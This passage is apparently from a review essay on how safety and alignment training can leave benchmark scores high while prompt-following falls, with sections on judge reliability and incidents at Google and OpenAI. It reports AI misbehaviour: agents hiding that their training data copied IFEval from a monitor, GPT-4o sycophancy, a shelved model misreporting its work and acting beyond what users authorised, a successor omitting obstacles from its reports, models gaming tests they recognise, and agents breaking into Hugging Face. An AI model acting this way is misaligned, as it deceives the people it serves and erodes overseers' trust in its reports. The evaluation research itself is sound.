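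The way the agents chose methods may have contributed, because they searched for the highest safety score among methods that passed the check, and a method could lose up to 11 to 13 points on IFEval without penalty. Some agents also seem to have treated IFEval as an obstacle. A monitor caught ten methods with training data designed to imitate a benchmark's format. In one case, the agent planned to present its formatting exercises as generic so they would not look copied from IFEval. None of the methods the monitor caught became a reported result.

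MMLU may have stayed steady partly because of how Chen and colleagues scored it. The model read each question as raw text, without the usual chat format, and did not have to write a reply. Training that changed how the model writes replies could therefore lower IFEval while leaving MMLU almost unchanged. CLIPScore has a similar problem with colours and positions, since both tests give little weight to the ability that changed.

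The results do not show that the safety aim caused the fall. Thirty minutes of training on any narrow set of examples might make a small model worse at following formatting instructions. To separate these two explanations, researchers would need to repeat the training on similar prompts with no safety content and rerun the three tests. The base models also have 2 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current systems.

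### The reverse pattern

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where scores on the constraint test held up better than scores on the other tests. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as incorrect legal advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. Its benchmark, EMERGE, covers eight open models and thirteen training sets, for a total of 104 trained models. The training made these models less aligned rather than more, but the capability tests show what narrow training can do to a language model.

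The tests were IFEval, GSM8K and ARC-Challenge (a set of multiple-choice science questions). The table gives the change in score, in points, for four of the training sets, averaged over the eight models. The last column is the unweighted average of the other three.

| Incorrect training examples about | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | −10.6 | −5.6 | −0.3 | −5.5 |
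| Finance | −4.1 | −4.6 | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| Medicine | −4.4 | +1.5 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Maths | −0.3 | −22.6 | +0.7 | −7.4 |

Across all thirteen training sets, IFEval scores changed by between −3.6 and +1.8 points, so narrow training does not always damage instruction-following first. This is partly because a model that has learned to give wrong answers loses accuracy but can still obey a word limit.

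One of the eight models, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed in behaviour after any of the training. This may be because, in 48 of its 64 layers, the method did not change the part that combines information across words. Including this model pulls the averages towards zero.

Domingues and colleagues also ran a type of control that the safety study lacked. For twelve of the thirteen training sets, they trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers. The average capability score rose by 0.14 points in these controls and fell by 1.36 points in the models trained on bad answers. This suggests that narrow training does not necessarily lower average capability, although Chen and colleagues used a different training method and the average here combines all three tests.

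The table below compares the studies on the two parts of the illusion.

| Study | Kind of training | Coarse score | Constraint score | Both parts in the same models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Composition reward | Image quality steady | GenEval up 32 points | No, composition improved |
| Wang, Fu and colleagues | Composition reward | Not compared here | Up 7.6% to 11.7% on average | No, composition improved |
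| Fang and colleagues | Several rewards together | Not in the comparison | GenEval falls as rewards are added, but stays above the base model | No |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Human preferences | Some benchmarks fell | More explicit constraints obeyed | No, the reverse |
| *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* | Reasoning | Maths improves | Compliance often falls | Similar, but not alignment training |
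| Chen and colleagues | Correcting ten faults | MMLU flat or up in 8 of 10 | IFEval down in 10 of 10 | Yes as a trend, but not firmly in any one model |
| Domingues and colleagues | Bad examples | ARC or GSM8K often falls | IFEval nearly steady | No, the reverse |

None of these studies firmly establishes both high benchmark scores and lost prompt-following in a single before-and-after comparison of a language model. They also don't test unlearning in language models, which would be the closest counterpart to concept erasure.

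### What a capability average can conceal

Chen and colleagues apply their check to each test separately, so their published results show which ability fell. Domingues and colleagues want to know whether apparent misbehaviour could just be a loss of competence. They average the three tests and flag a model when that average drops by more than five points and misalignment also rises. They also publish the separate scores. However, their rule would miss many losses of competence if it were used as a general check on alignment training.

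If two of the three test scores don't change, the third can fall by as much as 15 points without lowering the average by more than five. The five largest IFEval falls in the safety study would each lower the average by only 3.2 to 4.0 points under that condition. The rule also requires misalignment to rise, but successful safety training lowers it, so the rule would never flag a successfully trained model, however much capability it lost.

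The average also depends on which tests are included. Domingues and colleagues leave out a test when its subject overlaps with the training data. For the models trained on incorrect maths, this removes the 22.6-point fall on GSM8K and changes the average from −7.4 to +0.2. The exclusion makes sense for their purpose, since the training was meant to teach the models to give wrong maths answers. But someone who read the +0.2 as a measure of general ability would be badly misled.

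An average also does not reflect abilities that none of its tests measure. Qwen3-8B's capability average rose by one point over the thirteen training sets, but the share of its free-form answers that judges rated as coherent fell by 26.5 points. IFEval was part of that average but did not reveal the problem, because a program can confirm that a reply has enough words and the right keywords without checking whether it makes sense.

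Domingues and colleagues found the same weakness in the usual measure of misalignment, which is the share of bad answers to eight fixed questions. Across their 104 models, this rate correlated at 0.84 with the average change in eight kinds of misbehaviour, so it was a fair guide to the overall change. But 68% of pairs of models with identical rates differed by more than 0.20 in at least one kind of misbehaviour, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase. Models trained on insecure code had a rate of zero even though they had become noticeably more discriminatory.

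## Failures that surfaced in released or nearly released systems

Incidents in commercial systems can show whether the gap between good scores and poor behaviour ever reaches users, but they are weaker evidence than controlled experiments about its cause. Companies rarely release the model as it was before a change, and they publish few of their internal scores, so outsiders cannot run the same test before and after. The known incidents are also a skewed sample, limited to faults that someone noticed or a company disclosed, so they cannot show how common such faults are.

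### Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024

Only the Gemini case concerns composition in the strict sense. In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot, using the Imagen 2 model. Within three weeks, users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) mentions Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers, as well as complaints that Gemini would not draw white people. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and published an explanation the next day.

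Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexual images and depictions of real people. It had also tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably does not want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for prompts where a range would be wrong. Raghavan's examples were "a Black teacher in a classroom", "a white veterinarian with a dog", and people in particular cultural or historical settings.

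If a model ignores "white" in the prompt about the veterinarian, a structured test could detect the error with one question. The historical prompts are harder to test because the requirement of historical accuracy is unstated. TIFA's questions about a prompt for Vikings would probably check whether the image contains Vikings, and an inaccurate picture could pass them all. Someone would have to write down the implied requirement before a test could check it.

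Range is also a property of a set of images, while accuracy depends on whether each image matches its prompt. A tester who generated 100 pictures of football players and counted the ethnicities would have seen the tuning work as intended, and would have found the fault only by using prompts that specified who should appear.

Raghavan describes a separate fault in which the model became more cautious over time than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. A score averaged over finished images leaves refusals out. If a system refuses 20 of 100 harmless prompts and gets 72 of the other 80 right, it is correct on 90% of the images it makes but satisfies only 72% of the requests.

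Raghavan gives no test results, so we do not know whether Google's evaluations looked good before the launch. He also does not say whether the tuning changed Imagen 2 or only how Gemini passed requests to it. The case shows that an effort to improve a system's behavior can override what users ask for, but it may not involve the same kind of change as the Stable Diffusion experiments. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned but did not describe the tests.

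### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI gave a much fuller account of its evaluations after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, agreed with them too readily, reinforced doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem from early usage and user feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

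OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, attributes the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations.

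Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A simplified example shows how changes that seem harmless separately can cause trouble in combination. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of the main signal and user ratings:

$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{main}} + w\,R_{\text{users}}$$

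In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer gets the higher reward as long as $w$, the weight on user feedback, is below one third. If $w$ starts at 0.15 and two changes each add 0.1, either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but both together raise $w$ to 0.35, and training begins to favour flattery. OpenAI published no weights, and the real changes did not all concern the reward.

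#### What the tests found before release

OpenAI used several kinds of checks before releasing an update, including an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their responses with those of other users.

| Check | What it covered | Finding before release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on behaviour |
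| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the update |
| Expert testing | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers to high-stakes questions | Not reported separately |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Not part of the release process | None |

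The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the training. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, even if its answers have become less honest. OpenAI later acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. Flow-GRPO's gains on GenEval raised a similar concern about overlap between training and testing.

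OpenAI therefore had to choose between trusting good measurements and heeding the unease of some testers. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later described this decision as "the wrong call". The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was giving automated evaluations and A/B tests more weight than its testers' judgment.

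The warning was less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but did not explicitly look for it in hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release. It also notes that testers often struggle to say what is wrong with an odd model, so basing a decision on their judgement feels risky.

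A sycophancy test could have measured what was only a vague impression, but it might not have stopped the update. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* argues that OpenAI should have had such a test and also asks what it would have shown. OpenAI would still have had to decide how much sycophancy was too much, and the trial users' approval would still have favoured release.

As with the illusion of high utility, the general evaluations in this case looked good while a specific behaviour got worse. But the update went against OpenAI's own guidelines rather than a constraint in a user's prompt. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Neither post reports whether the update made GPT-4o better or worse at following explicit instructions, such as a word limit.

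After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates before general release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a release because of a model's behaviour. It had planned to introduce GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

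*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, describes two faults in the shelved model. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report accurately what it had or had not done. It also had trouble with "scope authorization", or staying within what the user had permitted. For example, a user who asks for a draft email has not authorized the model to send it. The model continued with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

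Other results favoured release. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the *Wall Street Journal* report, describes the model as better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. It was also less prone to "laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. A test that counted only finished tasks could reward a model for persisting when it should have stopped to ask.

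Jain's remark helps explain why the two abilities need separate tests, but it does not establish why GPT-6.1 Astra got worse. None of these accounts identifies a training change that caused either fault, so the case is not evidence that alignment training was responsible. The faults also concern limits on a model's actions and the honesty of its reports, rather than counts, colours or arrangements.

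OpenAI did not name the tests that revealed the faults. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September for the previous model, has separate sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users. One of the tests it describes used a broken search tool. OpenAI may well have run the same tests on GPT-6.1 Astra, which would explain how it found a decline in two areas while the model improved in others.

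A test result stops a release only if the company has a standard and is willing to apply it. Jain told reporters that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The reports don't give the model's scores or the level it had to reach. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. That summer, hundreds of its internal agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and a week before the announcement OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models. GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of those models, but without that pressure the same results might not have stopped its release.

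#### The model that OpenAI released instead

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception". So does *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card OpenAI published nine days after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but the September card lists no test by that name.

According to *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI often creates a fixed set of tasks after it identifies a failure. One such evaluation measures whether models conceal or misrepresent obstacles that prevent them from completing a task. Its timing is consistent with a response to GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI has not stated a connection.

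GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This finding comes from OpenAI's system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's evaluations caught the decline and the company reported it, but an average over all the alignment tests could easily have hidden it.

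The decline resembles one of the faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, yet OpenAI released this model. The decline may have been much smaller this time, but outsiders cannot compare the two models without scores for GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) also reports OpenAI's claim that the new model's slides, documents and spreadsheets follow users' directions more closely. If so, the model got better at meeting the constraints in a request but less reliable at reporting what had gone wrong.

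Even a specific test may not predict how often a model will misbehave after release. A model may recognize that it is being tested and respond to what it thinks is being measured. OpenAI calls this metagaming. In one of the company's studies, models that often did this respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models, though it did not accurately measure how often they misbehaved.

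## How far structured tests agree with people

Structured tests use programs to check images for details such as three dogs or a brown banana, so the losses they found after safety alignment could come partly from the programs' mistakes. Several teams have compared such programs' judgments with people's, and the agreement depends heavily on the test, the kind of constraint and the models that made the images.

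### GenEval and newer image models

When GenEval appeared in 2023, it agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the annotators were unanimous. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked whether it still did in *GenEval 2*. They collected 23,226 judgements of images from eight models, with three people judging each image. The table covers the images made from GenEval's original 553 prompts. The last column is the human score minus GenEval's, with small mismatches due to rounding.

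| Model | GenEval score | Human score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

GenEval's scores were slightly higher than human ratings for the oldest model and lower for all the others. Gemini also came third on GenEval, although people ranked it first. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, because the test stays the same while the images being scored change. GenEval uses an object detector trained on COCO photographs and an early version of CLIP to classify colours, neither of which was built for the output of recent models.

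Some of GenEval's rules also reject correct images. To check colour, the program removes the background around an object, which works badly for objects with holes. To check position, it compares the rectangles around two objects and rejects the image if they overlap too much. A correct picture of a suitcase under a table is likely to fail, because the suitcase lies largely inside the table's rectangle.

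These fixed flaws may explain much of the growing gap. Let $p$ be the share of images that people would pass, $a$ the share of those correct images that the program also passes, and $b$ the share of incorrect images that it passes by mistake. The reported score is then

$$R = a\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

A straight line fitted to the eight pairs of scores gives $a = 0.85$ and $b = 0.15$, and comes within five points of every GenEval score in the table. A program with these error rates would agree with people on about 85% of images, close to the original 83%. As models improve, the program has more correct images to reject and fewer incorrect ones to pass, so the gap grows even if its error rates stay the same. Gemini's score is 4.5 points below the line, which suggests that its images are somewhat harder for the program to judge.

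The evidence of real drift is better for VQAScore, in which a vision-language model answers a single question about whether the image shows the whole prompt. Kamath and colleagues ran it with three judge models, released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each judge was good at telling correct images from incorrect ones when the image model was older than the judge, but became steadily worse on image models released later.

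### What Soft-TIFA does instead

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each with between three and ten "atoms", which are objects, attributes, counts or relations. "Three pink pigs" has three. For scoring, Kamath and colleagues replaced the detector and CLIP with Soft-TIFA, which asks a vision-language model one question per atom. It records the probability $P(a_i)$ that the model gives to the correct answer, and combines the $N$ probabilities in two ways:

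$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(a_i), \qquad \text{GM} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(a_i)\Big)^{1/N}$$

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates the share of atoms that are right. The geometric mean (GM) penalises a single bad atom more heavily and is meant to show whether the whole prompt succeeded. If the judge assigns a probability of 95% to the pigs being present, 95% to their colour being right and 10% to there being three of them, the AM is 0.67 and the GM is 0.45.

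Kamath and colleagues measured agreement with people by AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen correct image above a randomly chosen incorrect one. With the same judge model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the GM version of Soft-TIFA reached 94.5%, VQAScore 92.4% and ordinary TIFA 91.6%. Soft-TIFA also lost less accuracy on image models newer than its judge, possibly because in an unfamiliar picture, a question about one object is easier to answer than one about the whole prompt.

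A method can rank images well and still give misleading scores. People found that Gemini satisfied 31.0% of prompts completely, but Gemini's GM score was 44.6. The GM was too high for all eight models, which is unsurprising, since an image with the wrong number of pigs can still score 0.45. The AM was closer, but it overrated the weakest model (40.8 against people's 33.7) and slightly underrated the strongest (82.8 against 84.4), which reduced the difference between them from 51 points to 42.

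GenEval 2 would also be a poor test of whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 fully satisfies fewer prompts after alignment. The slightly newer version 2.1 fully satisfied only 2.5% of the benchmark's prompts, so version 1.4's score would have almost no room to fall.

### Agreement by kind of constraint

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve automatic scores with human ratings of 2,400 images from T2I-CompBench++. The images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, and from four methods designed to improve composition. The comparison includes the base model used in most of the safety experiments, but no safety-aligned model.

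The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 when a score ranks the images as people do and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated.

| Category | TIFA | CLIPScore | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.684 | 0.282 | DA Score, 0.772 |
| Shape | 0.336 | 0.291 | ImageReward, 0.520 |
| Texture | 0.423 | 0.535 | ImageReward, 0.734 |
| 2D position | 0.311 | 0.369 | VQAScore, 0.533 |
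| 3D position | 0.195 | 0.315 | DSG, 0.427 |
| Number | 0.526 | 0.223 | TIFA, 0.526 |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.351 | 0.439 | HPS, 0.535 |
| Complex prompts | 0.519 | 0.276 | VQAScore, 0.638 |

No score matches human judgement best in every category. DA Score, DSG and TIFA are based on separate questions about the image, while ImageReward and HPS each give a single score from a model trained on human preferences. ImageReward matched human judgement better than TIFA in five of the eight categories, so question-based scores are not necessarily closer to human judgement.

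Of the twelve metrics, TIFA agrees best with people on number and second best on colour, two of the abilities involved in the vase and banana examples, but it does poorly on position. CLIPScore agrees with people more than TIFA does in four categories, including both kinds of position. This is a problem for any argument that assumes TIFA is right and CLIPScore is wrong. DES's largest loss on TIFA was on food, which none of these categories covers.

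B-VQA, the score T2I-CompBench++ uses for colour, shape and texture, correlated with human judgements at 0.610 for colour, 0.388 for shape and 0.690 for texture. The low figure for shape is another reason to doubt the finding that most methods for removing nudity made the model better at drawing shapes.

CLIPScore does much worse on other images. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) compared evaluators with human ratings on seven collections of images, and CLIPScore had the lowest Spearman correlation on six. On the images from GenEval's own human study, the correlation was 0.07 for CLIPScore, 0.48 for GenEval and 0.60 for the GenEval 2 method. Marjit and colleagues were promoting their own evaluator, but that gives them no obvious reason to favour GenEval over CLIPScore.

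These correlations are for single images, whereas the before-and-after experiments compare averages over hundreds or thousands of images. A program that is often wrong about single images can still give an accurate average if its mistakes in both directions cancel out, as they nearly did for Stable Diffusion 2.1 on GenEval. The answering model also matters, although Hu and colleagues reported that TIFA was robust to this choice. The 91.6% AUROC with a recent Qwen model is encouraging because Yousaf and colleagues also used a Qwen model, but GenEval 2's short, formulaic prompts may be easier to check than TIFA's.

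#### Harder prompts and stricter checks

In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) tested model judges on prompts written to provoke 27 kinds of failure. They generated more than 3,750 images with five models, and a person labelled whether each image contained the intended failure. They then kept only the prompts on which at least one model succeeded and one failed. On average, VQAScore agreed with the human label 57.7% of the time and their own judge agreed 67.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing on a yes-or-no label.

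VQAScore agreed with people on 84% of images for colour binding but on less than 30% for written text. Hayes and colleagues counted an image as correct only if its VQAScore was at least 0.9, so some of the disagreement may come from that threshold. They also found that judges were more likely to confirm that an image was correct when they could see the original prompt. For counting, they ask how many objects the image contains without mentioning the number requested.

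Model judges do better on less contrived tasks. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a model's ratings of how well images matched their prompts correlated with human ratings at 0.70, about as closely as people's ratings correlated with each other. The model was too lenient about visual defects, such as unreadable text.

Results in *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) suggest further caution about small changes in automatic scores. The paper's method checks an image one requirement at a time, then edits or redraws it until the checks pass. It raised the GenEval 2 score (GM) from 34.2 to 71.5 and, on DrawBench's more natural prompts, raised VQAScore from 0.856 to 0.896. But in a blind comparison of 800 pairs of DrawBench images, people showed no significant preference for its images over those of any of the four alternatives, even when asked which matched the prompt better.

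People did not judge the GenEval 2 images, so the study does not refute the larger gain. But it shows that an automatic score can rise four points without people clearly noticing a difference, and the same could be true of a four-point drop.

Mun and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, review 1,000 of the checker's decisions. When the checker passed a requirement, the reviewer agreed 91.7% of the time, but the checker passed only 61.8% of the requirements that the reviewer considered satisfied. Like GenEval, the checker was too strict, though here it was compared with a model rather than a person.

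### Could judge error explain the loss?

Safety alignment can change how a model's pictures look as well as what they contain. If a judging program is less accurate on the new look, its scores could show a loss of prompt-following where people would see none. This is a realistic concern, because Marjit and colleagues give examples of detector-based scoring failing on artistic styles that are rare in the detector's training data.

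If the program's error rates stay the same, however, they cannot create a loss. Writing $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the true scores before and after alignment, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ for the reported ones, the earlier formula gives

$$R_0 - R_1 = (a-b)(p_0-p_1)$$

A fixed bias towards passing or failing images cancels out of the measured loss, but random mistakes make the loss look smaller than it is. With the values fitted to GenEval, $a-b$ is 0.70, so a true loss of ten points would appear as seven.

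The cancellation fails when $a$ or $b$ changes along with the style. Suppose that alignment did no damage but made the judge more likely to reject correct answers. For an aligned model, call the new pass rate for correct answers $a'$. If $b$ stays the same, the false loss is

$$R_0 - R_1 = (a-a')\,p_0$$

The base model scored about 76% on TIFA. If that is its true score, $a$ would have to fall by about 2 percentage points to explain all of RECE's loss, by 6 for DES and by 21 for Safe-CLIP. A fall of 2 points seems quite possible. A fall of 21 seems less likely, because it would be as bad as GenEval's error on Gemini, where GenEval rejected at least 19% of the images that people accepted. Gemini differs from the models of GenEval's time far more than an aligned copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 differs from the original.

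Judge error is also a less likely explanation because Yousaf and colleagues found losses on four benchmarks with different judges, including a Qwen model, GPT-4o and an object detector. A change of style that caused errors in one judge would not necessarily cause them in the others.

The pattern within GenEval is more informative. DES, RECE, AdvUnlearn and SLD barely changed the score for single objects but clearly lowered the score for two. The same detector checks both, so if it had stopped recognising objects in the new style, the single-object score should have fallen too. This argument isn't conclusive, because objects in a crowded picture may be smaller and harder to detect, but style alone seems unlikely to cause such a difference.

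FID roughly indicates how much the overall look of the images changed. DES's images were slightly closer to real photographs than the base model's, so there is no sign that they moved away from the kind of images the judges were trained on. Safe-CLIP's FID nearly doubled, which makes a change in the judges' accuracy more likely, but its loss in prompt-following is also much larger.

#### When several judges make the same mistake

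Agreement between judges is weaker evidence if they share a bias. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares training an image model by reinforcement learning with having the untrained model make 16 images and a vision-language model pick the best. People saw a larger gap between the two methods than the model judges did. All three vision-language judges passed far more of the incorrect images chosen this way than of the incorrect images from the trained model. Adding a judge from a different model family did not remove the bias.

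In that experiment, a vision-language model had selected the images, which favours mistakes that such models overlook. Most safety methods involve no such selection. The clearest exception is *SafeDiffusion-R1*, which rewarded images that a CLIP-like scorer rated highly. GenEval uses CLIP to check colours, so the method's GenEval gain is more suspect in this respect than the losses of DES or MACE.

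A changing bias can also hide damage. Erasure sometimes distorts the requested objects without removing them, as Amara and colleagues found with UCE. A detector may fail to recognise a distorted object, while a vision-language model may accept one that a person would reject. TIFA could therefore understate the loss for some methods and overstate it for others.

### The human study that is missing

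No study appears to have asked people to check whether a model's images meet each constraint in the prompt, both before and after safety alignment. This is the main evidence missing for the claim of a hidden loss.

Amara and colleagues came nearest when they compared images from before and after erasure. As in the SLD study, people gave one answer about the whole image's fit to the text, and the images showed concepts related to the erased one.

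*Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* (2025) had 40 people judge images after erasure, including whether classes similar to the erased one, such as related dog breeds, had survived. Participants noticed that Receler harmed these similar classes, which agrees with the automatic results on EraseBench. They did not judge counts, colours or arrangements.

In *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), three people rated 120 images made with methods that keep an unwanted concept out of a picture. A model judge also rated how well the images matched their prompts, and its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.71 with the people's. This is some evidence that a model can judge such images much as people do. But each image got one rating from 1 to 5, and 15 images per method are too few to show whether the judge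 rated some methods more strictly than others.

The missing study could be small. Having three people judge the images for all 553 GenEval prompts, from a base model and one aligned version, would take 3,318 judgements, about a seventh of what Kamath and colleagues collected. The study is unnecessary for models that draw the same brick wall for every prompt, but it could show whether people notice the loss in DES or RECE, which drop only a few points.

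## Evaluation designs that would show the loss earlier

Developers could have seen some of these losses sooner through a different analysis of the images they already had. Detecting other losses requires new prompts, tests during training or human judges.

### Counting whole prompts

TIFA's score is the average share of questions answered correctly. Someone who asks for two red vases on a table wants the whole request met, so a measure closer to what users experience is the whole-prompt pass rate, the share of images that satisfy every constraint in their prompt. When the average falls slightly, the pass rate can fall by a much larger proportion.

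TIFA prompts have 6.3 questions on average, as Yousaf and colleagues report. If every question has the same chance $p$ of a correct answer and errors are independent, the pass rate is $p^{6.3}$. The base model scored 76.3% and DES 71.6%, which gives

$$0.763^{6.3}\approx 0.18, \qquad 0.716^{6.3}\approx 0.12$$

DES lost only 6% of the average score, but on this calculation it lost a third of its fully correct images.

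The errors tend to cluster in the same images. TIFA has two questions about each element, and if a vase is missing, the questions about its colour and number usually fail too. When errors cluster, the same number of wrong answers affects fewer images, so the pass rate is higher and its relative fall is smaller than if the errors were independent.

| Assumption about errors | Base model | DES | Relative fall |
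|---|---|---|---|
| All questions independent | 18% | 12% | 33% |
| The two questions about an element always agree | 43% | 35% | 18% |
| All questions about an image agree | 76% | 72% | 6% |

The true fall could lie outside this range. DES got about 1,200 more questions wrong than the base model. The pass rate would not change if all the extra errors fell on images that already had an error, but it would fall by about 30 points if each spoiled a different image that had been perfect. Calculating the true fall requires the individual answers. Yousaf and colleagues needed those answers to calculate their averages, so they could also have reported the pass rate with almost no extra work.

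GenEval already uses a program that checks each element of a prompt and then marks the whole image right or wrong (*GenEval*, 2023). This may partly explain why seven of the eight methods lost a larger percentage on GenEval than on TIFA, although the two tests also use different prompts and judges.

A pass rate can mislead in two ways. When a weak model faces long prompts, almost every image fails even before alignment, so the pass rate has little room to fall. The judging program's errors also add up across constraints. If it wrongly rejects 5% of satisfied constraints, it will fail about 26% of images that satisfy all six constraints in a prompt.

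### Arithmetic and geometric means

The geometric mean that Kamath and colleagues use in GenEval 2 is a compromise between an average and a pass rate. Suppose two models each draw four images with four constraints per image, and the judge gives a probability of 0.95 to each satisfied constraint and 0.10 to each broken one. Model A breaks one constraint in every image. Model B satisfies every constraint in the first three images and breaks all four in the last.

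| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Geometric mean, averaged over images | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Whole-prompt pass rate | 0% | 75% |

The geometric mean distinguishes the models, which the arithmetic mean cannot do, but it also depends on the judge's confidence. If the judge gave the broken constraints 0.01 instead of 0.10, model A's geometric mean would fall from 0.54 to 0.30 with no change in its images, while its arithmetic mean would fall only from 0.74 to 0.72. Alignment that changes how images look could therefore change the geometric mean by changing the judge's confidence.

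The choice of mean can change which model ranks higher. *Look Back to Move Forward* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists GenEval 2 results for Google's Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) and its successor.

| | Nano Banana | Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 44.6 | 63.4 |
| Average of the five skills | 83.5 | 81.7 |
| Objects | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| Attributes | 91.4 | 95.1 |
| Position | 70.2 | 83.7 |
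| Count | 70.1 | 76.4 |
| Verbs | 86.7 | 56.1 |

The newer model is far ahead on the geometric mean but slightly behind on the skill average, mostly because of verbs. Its verb score is suspect because the two columns come from different papers, which may have scored verbs differently. Every model whose results come from the second paper scores low on verbs. Qwen-Image scores 71.1 in the first, while a later version scores 22.1 in the second. Still, the example shows how one skill can dominate an equally weighted average of skills, even if few questions test it.

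A report could give all three figures. Wang, Zhao and colleagues combine two of them when they train a system that repeatedly edits images. Their reward is the number of constraints the image passes plus a quarter of its geometric mean, so the geometric mean only breaks ties between images that pass the same number of constraints.

### Comparing each prompt with itself

Some prompts are much harder than others, and this variation adds noise to a comparison between two models. A paired comparison removes much of this noise by giving both models the same prompts and random seeds, then counting how many outcomes differ.

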